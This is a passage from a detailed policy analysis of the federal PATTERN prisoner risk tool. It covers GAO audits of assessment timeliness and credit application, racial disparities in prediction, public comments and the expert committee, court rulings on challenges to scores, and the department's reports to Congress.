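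Predicting reconviction instead of rearrest would exclude arrests that don't lead to a guilty plea or proof of guilt in court. The Justice Department rejected this option when it built PATTERN because about half of the reconviction data was missing. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (2023) reports that in September 2023 the Bureau's research office began working with data science professors and students at the University of California, Berkeley. Their Recidivism Coding Project is meant to let the Bureau analyze criminal records for more than rearrest. The Bureau said this would make it the first part of the Justice Department to do so.

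The institute wrote in August 2024 that it did not know when reconviction data might be available. In January 2026, more than two years after the announcement, GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether the researchers could collect and use the data.

Even complete reconviction data would have drawbacks. Reconvictions are rarer than rearrests, so the violent scales would be harder to estimate, especially for women. Waiting for court cases to finish would further delay tests that already come out late. Convictions also depend on prosecutors' choices and the quality of a person's defense, so they may carry biases too. And if some states report court outcomes less completely than others, a group concentrated in those states would look safer than it is. These are reasons to test both outcomes side by side before choosing one, but the department cannot do that until it has the reconviction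 data.

### What the duty to reduce disparities has forced

The disparity clause has made the department measure disparities and publish the results. Each review gives figures for five groups, although most studies of criminal justice risk tools compare only two. Outsiders have no access to the underlying arrest records, so without these figures they could not know that the overprediction for Black men had grown. The clause also gave the Attorney General a reason to move the cut points in 2022, and the institute cites it when explaining why it consulted experts.

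The reviews have not forced a change to PATTERN's points. The December 2021 review warned that the disparities might be growing, and the next two confirmed this for Black men, but version 1.3 was still current when GAO completed its audit in January 2026. The August 2024 review calls differential prediction the institute's leading concern about PATTERN, but the law sets no deadline for addressing it.

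The institute's explanations are partly persuasive. No tool can satisfy all definitions of fairness, and the professional standards for psychological and educational tests do not require exact parity between groups. Those standards do call for follow-up studies of group differences where feasible, and the institute has done some. But neither argument explains why the department has not updated points that have become less accurate for one group over time.

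Congress addressed differential impact in a separate provision. Section 610 of the First Step Act requires the Bureau of Justice Statistics to collect and publish the number of prisoners at each risk level by age, sex, race and sentence length, but does not require anyone to act on those figures. The duty to send them to the House and Senate judiciary committees began in December 2019 and lasts seven years, so it is due to expire around the end of 2026. The duty to collect them has no end date.

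## Audits of the tool in daily use

GAO looked into whether staff score people on time, whether staff understand the result, and whether a low score gets anyone out of prison sooner, none of which the validation studies could show. It did so in two audits of the whole system, from March 2023 and January 2026, and in a February 2026 audit of halfway houses.

For the January 2026 audit, GAO obtained SENTRY data from 2022 through 2024 on all 139,896 sentenced people who were in federal prisons on March 30, 2024. The auditors also visited four of the Bureau's roughly 120 prisons, where they interviewed staff and 16 prisoners and read those prisoners' files. The visits help explain the data, but they covered too few prisons to show how common a problem is, which the data can do.

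### A new use for hand-calculated scores

Staff had been using PATTERN for about two months when the Attorney General gave the scores a use that Congress had not mentioned. In a memorandum of March 26, 2020, William Barr told the Bureau to move suitable prisoners to home confinement because of the pandemic. He listed factors for staff to weigh, including age and health, the prison's security level, conduct, the offense, plans for reentry, and the PATTERN score. Prisoners above minimum risk would not get priority. Home confinement was normally limited to six months or 10 percent of the sentence, whichever was less. The CARES Act, signed on March 27, allowed the Bureau to exceed that limit once the Attorney General found that the emergency was materially affecting the Bureau.

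Barr's rule made the line between minimum and low risk important, although the credit rules treat those two levels alike. Only 17 percent of men in the developers' test group were at minimum risk. Older men had a better chance of reaching that level, since age can account for 35 points on the general scale, but a sick man in his forties with a long criminal record had little chance. The typing error that counted men with 9 or 10 points as minimum risk had barely affected credits, but under Barr's rule it could help decide who got priority for going home.

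Staff were also still adding up the points by hand and often getting them wrong. Nobody had tested how well the tool predicts conduct on home confinement, and the First Step Act does not require the department to test the tool before using it for a new kind of decision.

### Automatic scores that staff cannot always explain

Bureau officials told GAO that automating the scores in August 2021 eliminated manual errors, saved labor and made assessments faster. Given how often the manual scores were wrong, automation was probably the biggest improvement in how the Bureau applies PATTERN.

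Automation also meant that staff no longer had to know the rules. Some case managers told the auditors that, because the process is automatic, they did not know what affects the results, and one did not know which factors go into a risk score. Others could explain exactly what would change a score. At one prison, staff wrongly believed that the number of credits depended on the hours a prisoner spent in a program.

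The First Step Act requires staff who administer the system to demonstrate their competence twice a year. The Bureau had no process for this. Officials argued that staff had been doing the work for years and that automation made a test unnecessary. That is reasonable if competence means adding up points correctly, but case managers also recommend programs, enter some of the data the software uses, and tell prisoners how to lower their risk.

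Several of the 16 prisoners described the effect. One said that a case manager handed over paperwork showing a score and a risk level but could not fully explain either. Another said a case manager had told them that the only way to lower the score was to get older. A prisoner rated high risk believed that a long criminal history permanently ruled out a lower level, even for someone who had earned a college degree and kept a clean record in prison.

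This prisoner was wrong, though not by much, according to the published points. A man aged 30 to 40 with the longest criminal record that the men's general scale counts gets 61 points for age and record, which is high risk. If nothing else adds to his score, he can get down to 39, the highest low-risk score, but only with every available deduction, including six points for having no drug problem. A man with a drug problem who completes residential treatment gets four points off instead of six, so his lowest possible score is 41, which is medium risk, until he turns 41 and loses another seven points. A case manager could tell him this only if they knew the scale as well as how to run the tool.

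### Were the assessments on time?

In 2023 GAO could not tell whether staff completed assessments on time, because the Bureau lacked complete and accurate data on assessment dates. By the January 2026 audit, the data had improved enough to check timeliness for the 57,902 people who entered prison between June 2022 and March 2024.

| Assessment | Deadline | Who set the deadline | Done on time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
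| First risk assessment | 28 days after arrival | Bureau | 75% |
| First risk reassessment | 365 days | Congress | 99.6% |
| First reassessments of risk and needs | 180 days, or 90 in the last year | Bureau | 70% to 79%, depending on the item |

The near-perfect result is for yearly reassessments, the easiest deadline to meet. Congress also called for "more frequent" reassessments of medium- and high-risk prisoners with under five years left, but it set no number of days, and the yearly figure does not measure compliance with that requirement. Staff completed 88 percent of the late first assessments within 60 days of arrival, and only 38 people never got a first assessment.

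The Bureau's own deadlines cause some of the delay. Prison staff have 28 days to assess a new prisoner, but a central office in Texas must first calculate the sentence, and it has up to 60 days to do so for sentences over 18 months. Staff at all four prisons the auditors visited blamed delays on missing sentence calculations, although GAO did not have the data to check this.

The 90-day rule for prisoners' last year in custody had a similar problem. SENTRY did not show staff when a prisoner had moved from the 180-day schedule to the 90-day one, and staff worked out the date of the next review by hand. Late 90-day risk reassessments most often came 61 to 90 days late, roughly when they would have been due under the 180-day schedule. Staff also said they sometimes pressed the button and the system recorded nothing. Officials replied that they had since fixed most such faults, or that the faults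 came from individual files.

An eligible prisoner does not lose credits when the first assessment is late, because the Bureau backdates the credits to the day of arrival. A late reassessment can reduce the credits a prisoner earns. If a prisoner's risk has fallen to low but staff record it 60 days late, the prisoner may earn 10 days of credit per 30 instead of 15 for those two months, a loss of about 10 days.

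### The upgrade that kept slipping

In 2023 GAO recommended that the Bureau record accurate assessment dates, monitor whether staff meet the deadlines, and correct the problems it finds. The Bureau agreed and proposed extending the application that already calculated time credits automatically, so that it would also run everyone's risk and needs assessments once a month. A prisoner who finished a program would then get a new score within weeks, and staff would not have to keep track of due dates. The Bureau first expected the upgrade to be working in September 2023.

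| Date | What Bureau officials told GAO |
| --- | --- |
| February 2024 | They expected to finish in September 2024 |
| August 2024 | A lack of resources had caused delays |
| September 2025 | They had paused the work |
| December 2025 | They would start once a new system had replaced SENTRY, which they expected in September 2026 |
| September 2026 | The new system was running, a month early |

The replacement took place in August 2026, when the Bureau of Prisons moved inmate record systems more than 40 years old to a cloud platform, according to its announcement *BOP Brings Decades Old Systems Into a Modern Era* (2026). The new system is called CICLOPS, short for Centralized Inmate Case Logistics Operations and Planning System.

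In September 2026 officials told GAO that staff could now see each person's assessments and eligibility in CICLOPS, and that software produced a time-credit worksheet every 30 days showing the dates of assessments. These changes make late assessments easier to notice, but they do not automate the monthly assessment. Bureau policy from May 2026 still has staff reassess prisoners at their scheduled reviews. GAO has asked for documents on the new arrangements and has kept all three recommendations open.

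Moving the records also changes where PATTERN gets its data. The Bureau could score everyone in custody from both the old and the new records, as reviewers did with two versions of the tool in 2020, to see whether the move changed any prisoner's level. The Act does not specifically require this check.

### Credits that depend on a code

Eligible prisoners earn credits for being in earning status, so mistakes in recording that status affect the date they can leave. Four of the 13 needs assessments are questionnaires prisoners fill in themselves, and anyone who does not complete them counts as having refused and earns no credits. Nearly 70 percent of new prisoners completed each questionnaire within 30 days. Some of the rest did refuse, but others ran out of time on the computer, skipped a question, or did not know it was required. One prisoner told GAO that a system error recorded a refusal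 after the prisoner had completed the questionnaires, which stopped credits for 62 days. At 10 days of credit for every 30 days in earning status, that would be a loss of about 20 days of credit.

A prisoner who declines a recommended program also stops earning credits, but prisons record refusals differently. Staff at one prison generally did not enter a refusal in SENTRY, because programs are voluntary and they did not want the person to lose credits. Staff elsewhere entered it after the prisoner had signed a form accepting the loss. Two people who decline the same program can therefore leave prison at different times. An email from headquarters had told staff at one prison that what counts as declining is subjective, and that they could put the person at the bottom of the waiting list instead of recording a refusal.

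The auditors found other implausible records. One showed a prisoner waiting more than 200 days for a six-to-nine-month program, then starting and completing it on the same day. In 97 cases, a prison's records showed a single participant in a program or activity, sometimes one that only runs with a group. Officials thought these entries were probably codes left over from a previous prison.

The damage to PATTERN itself is probably limited, because GAO judged the data on completed programs generally accurate, and completions are what lower most program-related scores. The bigger problem for the tool is how few programs people complete. Over the three years, 32,684 of the 139,896 people (23 percent) completed no program or activity. Some of them had only just arrived, but nearly half had been in prison for at least three years. Of the 16 prisoners whose files the auditors read, 10 had been on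 a waiting list for at least one program for more than two years. Prisoners can still earn credits while waiting, but they cannot get the point reductions that would lower their risk level.

### From a low score to an actual release

The Act rewards credits in two ways, and the Bureau has been far better at delivering one than the other. The first 365 days of credit bring forward the start of supervised release. By GAO's counts, from the end of March to the end of December 2024 the Bureau applied all of these credits for 98 percent of the people who could have started supervised release early (12,373 of 12,637). Credits beyond 365 days count toward prerelease custody, in a halfway house or at home. For 71 percent of the people who could have moved to prerelease custody in the same nine months (21,190 of 29,934), the Bureau did not apply all the credits they had earned.

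| Situation on December 31, 2024 | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved, with all credits applied | 8,744 | 29% |
| Moved, with only some credits applied | 5,107 | 17% |
| Still in prison | 16,083 | 54% |

Nearly all of these people had scored minimum or low risk at their last two assessments, and the rest had received a warden's approval, so PATTERN was no longer keeping them in prison. The count does not show how long each person waited. Someone who became eligible in late December 2024 counts the same as someone who had waited since March.

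GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026), the February audit of halfway houses, repeats the 71 percent figure and credits it to the January audit. It also reports that the Bureau does not know how many people are overdue for transfer. When the auditors asked in August 2025, officials said the dates were in individual files, and finding out could have meant reading tens of thousands of them.

Staff and officials gave several reasons for the delays. Until October 2024, staff began arranging a transfer 17 to 19 months before a person's projected release date. That date ignored credits the person had yet to earn, so staff started too late for people who could leave much earlier. The Bureau then introduced a planning date that assumes the prisoner will keep earning credits at the current rate. Some people also had detainers, and case managers said that covering guard shifts and other duties kept them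 from the paperwork.

Prerelease custody was also short of places. The Act requires the Bureau's director to ensure there are enough for everyone eligible. At the end of September 2024, the Bureau was using 91 percent of its contracted halfway-house beds and 121 percent of its contracted home confinement places. Officials in the branch that runs halfway houses said there was no significant national backlog, though houses in some regions were full. Staff at all four prisons said the lack of beds was the main reason people did not get their full time. Both could be right, because the Bureau prefers to place people near their homes and a free bed in another state does not help much. But the Bureau had never assessed its total need, so nobody could settle the question.

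The Bureau may have made the shortage worse by paying halfway houses late about 70 percent of the time in fiscal 2023 and 2024. One halfway-house representative told GAO that this had made some operators reluctant to bid for new contracts. Gretta Goodwin, who directs GAO's work on justice, says in NOTUS's *Bureau of Prisons Wastes Millions Holding Inmates It Could Transfer* that people who reach a halfway house late may not have enough time there to prepare for life outside.

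Wrong dates in the computer systems added to the delays. In July 2025 the Bureau's director, William Marshall, said that prisoners had been blaming staff for delays when the systems did not always show the right dates (Bureau of Prisons, 2025). He set up a task force to calculate home confinement dates by hand. These dates depend on risk scores, which the Bureau had stopped calculating by hand four years earlier. In August the Bureau of Prisons (2025) reported that the task force was starting with people already in halfway houses and would turn to those still in prison as beds became free.

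Release records also had errors that could affect future tests of PATTERN. SENTRY contained conflicting release information for 1,155 of the 12,637 people who could have gone to supervised release. GAO followed the Bureau's advice on which data to trust, but the result was still wrong for about half of these people. Some whom the Bureau had officially released were still in a federal prison because immigration authorities wanted custody of them. The validation studies depend on accurate release dates because their three-year follow-up starts on the day of release.

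### Asking the warden

Medium- and high-risk prisoners can petition the warden, which could correct some of PATTERN's false positives. But the Bureau did not set up a petition process until November 2022, and its six regional offices received only 304 petitions from February 2023 through February 2025. They approved 36, or 12 percent, all from people at medium risk. At the end of 2024, about 25,000 medium- and high-risk prisoners were eligible to earn credits, though many would not yet have earned enough to use them.

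In practice the tool's rating is nearly always final. Prisoners can petition, but the Bureau's conditions are stricter than the Act's. To show the "good faith effort" to lower risk that Congress asked for, a prisoner needs three years of clean conduct and, if staff recommended a residential program, must have completed one in the last five years. The first condition appears to rule out anyone who has served less than three years. Only half of the 16 prisoners in the audit knew that they could petition, and one said the warden had told people that nobody at medium or high risk would get approval.

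### The needs assessment

The Act also requires yearly validation of SPARC-13, which the Bureau launched in January 2020. But the National Institute of Justice did not publish a validation of it until September 2024. The institute reported faults in some of the assessments and said that, on average, about 95 percent of people with a given need were not in a program for it. Treatment for substance use had the highest participation, at about 11 percent.

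The Bureau objected that this was a snapshot of a single day and that its own data showed more people in programs. The institute also noted that some programs are for people close to release and called the finding provisional. GAO's count of people who completed nothing over three years avoids the snapshot problem and also suggests low participation.

The National Institute of Justice made ten recommendations. Two concern evidence. The evaluators need more detailed data, including recidivism records and the components of each PATTERN score, and someone should check whether different staff members rate the same person alike. Four would change the instrument. The Bureau should rate each need on a scale instead of yes or no, use established tests where they exist, properly reassess the most important needs during a sentence, and eventually merge SPARC-13 with PATTERN. The other four are for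 a modern computer system, more staff, programs that match the needs found, and refresher training for case managers.

The recommendation on reassessment makes sense because the software only looks at records when staff press the button to reassess 12 of the 13 needs. A prisoner who reported no problem with anger on arrival can acquire an anger need by getting an incident report for fighting, without answering the questions again. Without recidivism data, the evaluators also cannot tell whether people with a given need reoffend more often, even though that link is the reason for assessing needs.

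In January 2025 Bureau officials said they agreed with many of the recommendations in principle, depending on resources. The Bureau has since replaced SENTRY, as the institute wanted, with a system called CICLOPS. It is uncertain whether CICLOPS is much better for tracking needs, since the Bureau described it as keeping SENTRY's core features behind an easier interface.

### What the Bureau changed in 2026

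The Bureau of Prisons' policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), which took effect on May 7, addresses some of the auditors' findings. Every prison must now have a committee, chaired by an associate warden, that meets at least quarterly and makes sure staff complete risk assessments on time. Regional committees monitor the prisons. The policy also clarifies that a prisoner who is already in a program for one of their needs, and cannot take on another, has not declined the second one.

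The policy changes little on other points. Staff are only "encouraged" to record refusals whenever possible, so prisons may keep treating the same behavior differently. A prisoner gets one chance at the electronic questionnaires, and a session that times out still counts as a refusal until staff provide a paper version. The policy provides for annual and job-specific training but has no test of competence. In July 2026 officials told GAO that they were turning training slides into a required course for all staff, but requiring the course would not by itself show that anyone had understood it.

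On September 24, 2026, the Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office that reports directly to the director. The office will oversee the calculation of credits, issue guidance and training materials, and monitor compliance with the Act. A central office makes sense because headquarters had relied on regions and prisons to apply the rules consistently. But the office is part of the agency whose compliance it monitors. The Act requires yearly audits, yet GAO found in January 2026 that headquarters had no process for monitoring consistency.

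All 21 recommendations from the three audits were still open in GAO's latest updates, from July to September 2026. Eight were from March 2023, six were from January 2026, and seven were in GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026). The Bureau had agreed to 19 of the 21. GAO was still waiting for the Bureau's first formal response on the seven in *Bureau of Prisons*.

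## What the expert committee, public comment and the courts changed

Besides GAO, an expert committee, members of the public and prisoners who went to court pressed for changes to PATTERN. The committee and the commenters had some success in January 2020, when the department was already revising the tool. Judges were the only outsiders who could order a change the department did not want, and in a series of rulings in 2025 and 2026 they left the scores unchanged.

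### The dispute over the committee's host

In April 2019, four days after the Department of Justice announced that the Hudson Institute would host the Independent Review Committee, civil rights groups objected that Hudson lacked the expertise in risk tools that the Act required of a host. The *Statement for the Record* (2019) from the ACLU, Justice Roundtable and The Leadership Conference reported that the only relevant item on Hudson's website was a blog post from that January. The groups believed that no more than three of the committee's six members met the Act's criteria, and they asked the National Institute of Justice to choose another host.

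Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, and Karen Bass, who chaired its crime subcommittee, made the same request. Their staff had asked department officials when, how and why they chose Hudson, and whether Hudson had ever studied or developed a risk tool. The officials answered each time that they did not know. Nadler and Bass also accused Hudson and its leaders of opposing the Act.

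John Walters, Hudson's chief operating officer and a member of the committee, testified that October that Hudson had never taken an institutional position on the Act and that its only role was to select and host qualified experts (Walters, 2019). His reply partly rebuts the charge of bias, since an institution can stay neutral while its leaders publish their own views, but it does not address the charge that Hudson lacked expertise.

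Walters' descriptions of the members give the critics some support. Two were professors who study corrections, one was a former senior Bureau official, and one ran Pennsylvania's prisons. The other two were Walters, a former White House drug policy director, and George Terwilliger, a lawyer and former acting attorney general. Walters mentions no work on risk tools by either of them, though Congress required every member to have such expertise. The department kept Hudson anyway, and the Act gave the objectors no way to challenge the choice.

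### What the committee did with its access

The committee had closer access to the tool's design than any other outsider. Members held weekly calls, sent the department written analyses, and told Attorney General Barr and his deputy about "major concerns" before the July 2019 release. At the committee's request, PATTERN's developers spent nearly 200 hours testing the model and variations of it. Walters said the tests were meant to correct errors, check reliability and remove bias.

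Those tests, which Walters described as statistical, did not expose the coding errors that outside reviewers found in 2020.

The committee also sought advice from nearly 85 outside organizations and individuals. The ACLU (2019) and allied groups received the request on June 4, about six weeks before the system was due, and mostly restated the concerns they had raised in April.

Charles Stimson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, writes in *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program* (2020) that the committee met senior department staff on October 7, 2019 and Barr on November 19, and that the department accepted many of its recommendations. As one clear example, he says the committee and other commenters wanted more items that can change in prison, and the department added credit for time without misconduct and counted more programs.

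The rest of the committee's influence is harder to trace because the Act did not require anyone to publish the advice that members gave the department in calls, meetings and papers. The word "many" implies that the department rejected some proposals, but outsiders cannot judge those rejections without knowing what the committee proposed and why.

In October 2019 Walters expected the committee to advise on the January rollout, study the prisoners whom Congress had barred from credits, and report to four congressional committees. The committee's legal term probably ended in July 2021, before the department had finalized the corrected weights or the new cut points.

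### What the public asked for in 2019

The Act's main provisions on the tool do not mention public comment, but the department invited it. It held listening sessions in April 2019 and again in September, after releasing the first version, and received about 175 comments.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, sent one of the most detailed public comments, which is included in Brennan Center for Justice's *Statement for the Record* (2019). The comment objects to using arrests to measure reoffending. In New York City in 2018, only 55 percent of felony arrests and 36 percent of misdemeanor arrests ended in a conviction, so a tool built on arrests treats many people as reoffenders even though no court convicted them of the new offense.

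The center also noted that a man could get 72 points on the general scale for his age and criminal history but lose at most 12 for completing programs. Surrendering voluntarily at the start of his sentence counted for 12 points, as much as completing more than 10 programs. Only a quarter of the people in the data had surrendered voluntarily, and the center understood that many of them were affluent.

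The center had also asked to see documents on BRAVO, the older Bureau instrument from which PATTERN takes its criminal history score. A Bureau analyst replied that the documents might be proprietary. Congress had ordered the department to publish the system, but the center could not check how staff calculated one of its most heavily weighted items.

Kara Gotsch of The Sentencing Project, a research and advocacy group, questioned whether prisoners could lower their scores at all. In her statement, published in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted to NIJ's September Listening Sessions* (2019), she cited the department's own figures showing that 49 percent of the people in the development data had completed no program, and that 57 percent of those who needed drug treatment had received none. Points for programs are little help to prisoners who cannot get a place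 in one, and the waiting lists that GAO later found support her concern.

Mary Graw Leary, who chaired a group that advises the US Sentencing Commission on crime victims, wanted a stricter system, and no revision could have satisfied both her and the Brennan Center. She argued that a conviction often understates what a person did, because prosecutors drop charges in plea bargains, so an interview with the victim should inform the risk assessment. She also wanted programs to count only if the prisoner had taken part meaningfully.

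The table matches the main requests with what the department did.

| Request | Who made it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace Hudson as host | Civil rights groups, Nadler and Bass | Hudson stayed |
| Add items that can change in prison | The committee and others | The department added credit for time without misconduct in January 2020 |
| Stop counting voluntary surrender | Brennan Center for Justice | The department dropped the item in January 2020 |
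| Give programs more weight | Brennan Center for Justice, The Sentencing Project | The maximum deduction for men fell from 12 points to 8 in 2020 and returned to 12 in 2022 |
| Reduce the effect of criminal history | Brennan Center for Justice, The Sentencing Project | The maximum for men rose from 30 points to 40 |
| Predict convictions, not arrests | Brennan Center for Justice and others | The department refused, citing missing data |
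| Use the same scale for men and women | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | The department refused |
| Use victims' accounts of the offense | Leary's advisory group | PATTERN still relies on the conviction |

The department mostly granted requests that it could meet with existing records and with little loss of accuracy. Even then, refitting the model could undo part of what commenters wanted, as it did with criminal history. It is also unclear which comments influenced the department. The department said it dropped voluntary surrender because of possible racial bias, but the Brennan Center had stressed privilege, and the committee may have asked for the same change.

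### The case for the department's refusals

Stimson thought some of the criticism had merit, but he defended most of the department's choices. His defense of the separate scales for men and women is persuasive. The Leadership Conference had cited *Craig v. Boren* against them, in which the Supreme Court in 1976 struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state's evidence linking sex to drunk driving was thin. Stimson replied that the evidence for different risk factors among men and women is much stronger, and that critics had faulted older tools for ignoring the difference.

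His defense of PATTERN's racial neutrality is weaker. Like the department, he relied on the similar AUCs for different groups, such as 0.81 for white men and 0.78 for Black men on the general scale. But if the tool added ten points to every Black man's score, many more Black men would be classified as medium or high risk, while their AUC would stay the same because their ranking would not change. Comparing AUCs therefore could not have revealed the overprediction that the yearly reviews later found.

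The department gave a better answer to another complaint about race. Critics had argued that the tool should not count a return to prison as reoffending if the person had only broken the conditions of supervised release, because this would disadvantage Black and Hispanic people. The department found that, among the 222,970 people in its data, these violations were the only reoffending recorded for 7.9 percent of white people, 7.5 percent of Hispanic people and 7.3 percent of Black people. Leaving these cases out would therefore lower the white rate slightly more than the Black rate and widen the gap. The department published the numbers, so critics could check this answer.

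### The 2022 sessions

In September 2022, after version 1.3 had come into use, the department held two more sessions. The National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022) lists nine submissions, including new ones from the Brennan Center and The Sentencing Project.

The ACLU again asked the department to predict convictions instead of arrests. The department had earlier refused, citing missing data and consistency with other agencies, and the ACLU said these reasons did not justify using a tool that unfairly keeps people in prison. Missing data is the more serious obstacle, but the ACLU's objection to the consistency argument is strong, because the department could use convictions to set PATTERN's points and still report rearrests for comparison with other agencies.

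As a partial step, the ACLU proposed leaving out returns to prison for technical violations and minor offenses, since the department should know why each person came back. It asked the department to test the change and publish the results. The department's 2020 analysis of supervised release violations had covered part of this, but it used the data behind the first version.

The department has since begun work on conviction data and new models, as commenters wanted, but by January 2026 it had not changed the points or the definition of reoffending. It could agree with some of the comments it had invited and still put off acting on them indefinitely.

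### Can a judge check a score?

Prisoners who cannot use their credits have turned to habeas corpus, a procedure in which a person in custody asks a judge to rule that the custody is unlawful. They often file without a lawyer.

James Dempster was serving 46 months for illegally possessing a gun. He had earned 260 days of credit but could not use them because he was rated medium risk. He argued that the Bureau had wrongly scored his offense as violent. In September 2025, Judge Adrienne Nelson of the federal court in Oregon held in *Dempster v. Salmonson* that the court had no power to review his individual score. She relied on section 3625 of title 18, which bars review of the Bureau's decisions under certain sections on imprisonment and release.

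A prisoner could dispute that reasoning. Nelson cited sections 3621 and 3624, which cover programs and release. The duty to assess risk is in section 3632, part of a separate subchapter that Congress added in 2018. But she was following other courts that had reached the same result.

Nelson could still review Dempster's broader claim that the Bureau was breaking the law by treating everyone with his type of conviction as violent. Dempster lost that claim partly because he had skipped the last step of the Bureau's complaint process. Nelson also held that the Supreme Court ruling he cited concerned a different statute and that the Bureau had discretion to define violent offenses for PATTERN.

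Fred Cloud's case shows what the limit on review can mean in practice. In a petition filed in November 2022, Cloud claimed that the Bureau had given him two points for a history of violence when he should have had none, and that those points kept him from being rated low risk. In March 2026, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia ruled in *Cloud v. Rokosky* that the court could not make the Bureau recalculate the score. Cloud had left prison in July 2025 after a commutation, so the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the two points were correct.

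### Challenges to the design of the tool

Frank Delorenzo did get a ruling on the design. He was serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery. His general score fell from 68 to 55 between April 2022 and April 2023, but he calculated that even if he took every available program, he would reach only medium risk before his release. The government replied that his case was premature, partly because he could not reach low risk. Ballou (2025), in *Delorenzo v. Nunley*, rejected that argument as fallacious, since Delorenzo was challenging the very fact that he could not reach low risk.

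Judge Robert Ballou then ruled against him on every claim. Ballou held that the department could also use fixed factors because the Act calls for "factors including" ones that can change. He noted that every court to address the question had agreed. But he did not reconcile "factors including" with the stricter wording of the Act's clause on the annual review.

He also held that prisoners are entitled to a meaningful opportunity to lower their risk level, not their sentence. He reasoned that Delorenzo had that opportunity because his score of 55 on the general scale was one point above medium risk. This appears to be a mistake. Delorenzo also had to reach medium risk on the violent scale, where his score of 40 was nine points too high, so losing one more point on the general scale would have left him at high risk. Programs, work, education and drug treatment can together take at most 11 points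 off the violent scale, and Delorenzo had probably already received some of those deductions.

Ballou cited the March 2023 validation study as strong evidence that PATTERN is valid. The yearly testing that Congress ordered thus gave the department a defense in court. The study also documented racial differences in prediction, but Delorenzo's claims did not concern race.

Other prisoners hoped to benefit from *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Ivoree Tinsley, who was rated high risk and had earned 200 days of credit, argued that judges no longer had to accept the Bureau's policy of withholding credits. In *Tinsley v. Carter*, decided in October 2025, Judge Julie Rubin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected the argument, holding that Congress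 itself had limited the use of credits to people at minimum or low risk.

Federal appeals courts read the limit the same way in *Torok v. Carter* (Fourth Circuit, 2025) and *Ladua v. Gunther* (Ninth Circuit, 2026), though neither decision is binding precedent. These rulings settle little about the tool, because the department, not Congress, decides who is low risk. *Loper Bright* may not help prisoners challenge that choice, because it still lets Congress leave decisions to an agency, within limits that courts enforce.

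In *Gatson v. Carter* (2025), Charles Gatson argued that the Bureau should not count his conduct from before the Act became law in December 2018, because prisoners earn no credits for programs they took before that date. He claimed that counting it violated the Constitution's ban on increasing a punishment after the crime. Judge Paula Xinis of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected the claim because a prisoner who cannot use credits serves, at worst, the sentence he would have served without the Act. The same reasoning makes it hard to attack any part of PATTERN as an added punishment.

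### Where courts have pushed back

Prisoners have done better when disputing how the Bureau counts credits. Rahshjeem Benson began his sentence in December 2020 but did not reach his assigned prison until March 2022. He claimed about 150 days of credit for programs he had taken in between. The Bureau refused the credit because it counts only programs taken after its risk and needs assessment, which staff gave him when he arrived.

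The government argued that the case was moot because Benson was by then at medium risk and could not use the credits. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Benson v. Warden FCI Edgefield* (2026), because he could still get two low ratings or a warden's approval. It held that the Act lets prisoners start earning credits when their sentence begins. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Habeas Corpus* (2026), the court sent the case back on April 22, 2026, and the lower court must decide, without deferring to the Bureau, whether the refusal complies with the Act. In a similar case from California, *Modeste v. Birkholz*, a judge ordered the Bureau to determine immediately whether a prisoner had earned credits before he reached his assigned prison.

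These prisoners could rely on the statute, which specifies when credits start and how many days each month of participation earns. Nelson likewise noted that the Bureau cannot withhold credits from someone it has already found eligible to use them. A low-risk prisoner can therefore ask a judge to enforce the credits, but a prisoner who believes the Bureau has wrongly rated him medium-risk usually cannot get a judge to check the rating. In August 2026, NACDL and NAFD (2026), two associations of defense lawyers, argued in a Supreme Court brief that the Act creates a mandatory right to earned credits. A ruling that it does could help the thousands of low-risk people still waiting for a transfer, but it would not by itself let a prisoner contest a score.

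Congress could have given judges more specific requirements to enforce. It could have defined a "meaningful opportunity" to mean that anyone who completes every recommended program and stays out of trouble has a realistic chance of reaching low risk before release. Delorenzo's calculation would then have been evidence that the tool violated the law. Congress could also have given prisoners a right to see the data behind their scores and to have an independent official correct errors by a deadline. That would have helped Cloud without requiring a judge to assess a regression model.

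## Reports to Congress and evidence on reoffending

Courts looked at PATTERN one prisoner at a time, while Congress, in section 3634, required the Attorney General to report every year on whether the whole system reduced reoffending and saved money. The reports went to the House and Senate judiciary committees and to the appropriations subcommittees that handle the Justice Department's budget.

The Department of Justice published the first report in December 2020 and three more in April 2022, April 2023 and June 2024. GAO wrote in January 2026 that the department had issued its reports as required. But the department published none in 2021, and in December 2025 it was still reviewing a fifth. A year later, the fifth report still seems to be unpublished.

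### What the reports left out

GAO checked the June 2024 report against the eight things Congress had asked for.

| Required topic | GAO's rating | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of activities | Full | – |
| Programs and their effectiveness | Partial | Which programs reduce reoffending, how many places they have, how many people are enrolled |
| Reoffending after release | Partial | Rates by prison and by assessed and reassessed risk |
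| Prison work programs | Partial | A strategy to expand them and the legal powers needed |
| Compliance with the rules on using the system | Full | – |
| Progress, including savings | Partial | Any estimate of savings |
| Budget savings and their reinvestment | Partial | Any estimate of savings |
| Dyslexia | Partial | Whether programs had become more effective |

GAO rated whether the department had covered each topic, not how well the Bureau was doing. The department got a full rating on the topic of compliance because it described the Bureau's work over the previous year.

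Some of the gaps were unavoidable, because nobody can measure long-term reoffending among people who have just left prison. But a lack of time does not explain why none of the four reports gave the capacity of each program, and the department did not need to wait three years to write a strategy for prison work. Congress wanted to know whether the Bureau could offer at least 75 percent of eligible minimum- and low-risk prisoners 20 hours of work a week.

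The Bureau of Prisons can also produce enrollment figures. In March 2026 the Bureau of Justice Statistics used Bureau of Prisons data to publish 2024 enrollments and completions by prison, program and risk level, as a separate section of the Act requires. The report does not give program capacity, only the number of prisons that offer each program.

GAO's criticism of the reoffending figures is slightly too harsh, because the Department of Justice did include a table of reoffending by each person's most recent PATTERN level. But the table left out the level at the first assessment, so Congress could not see whether people whose risk fell in prison later reoffended less.

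### A duty that ended before the evidence existed

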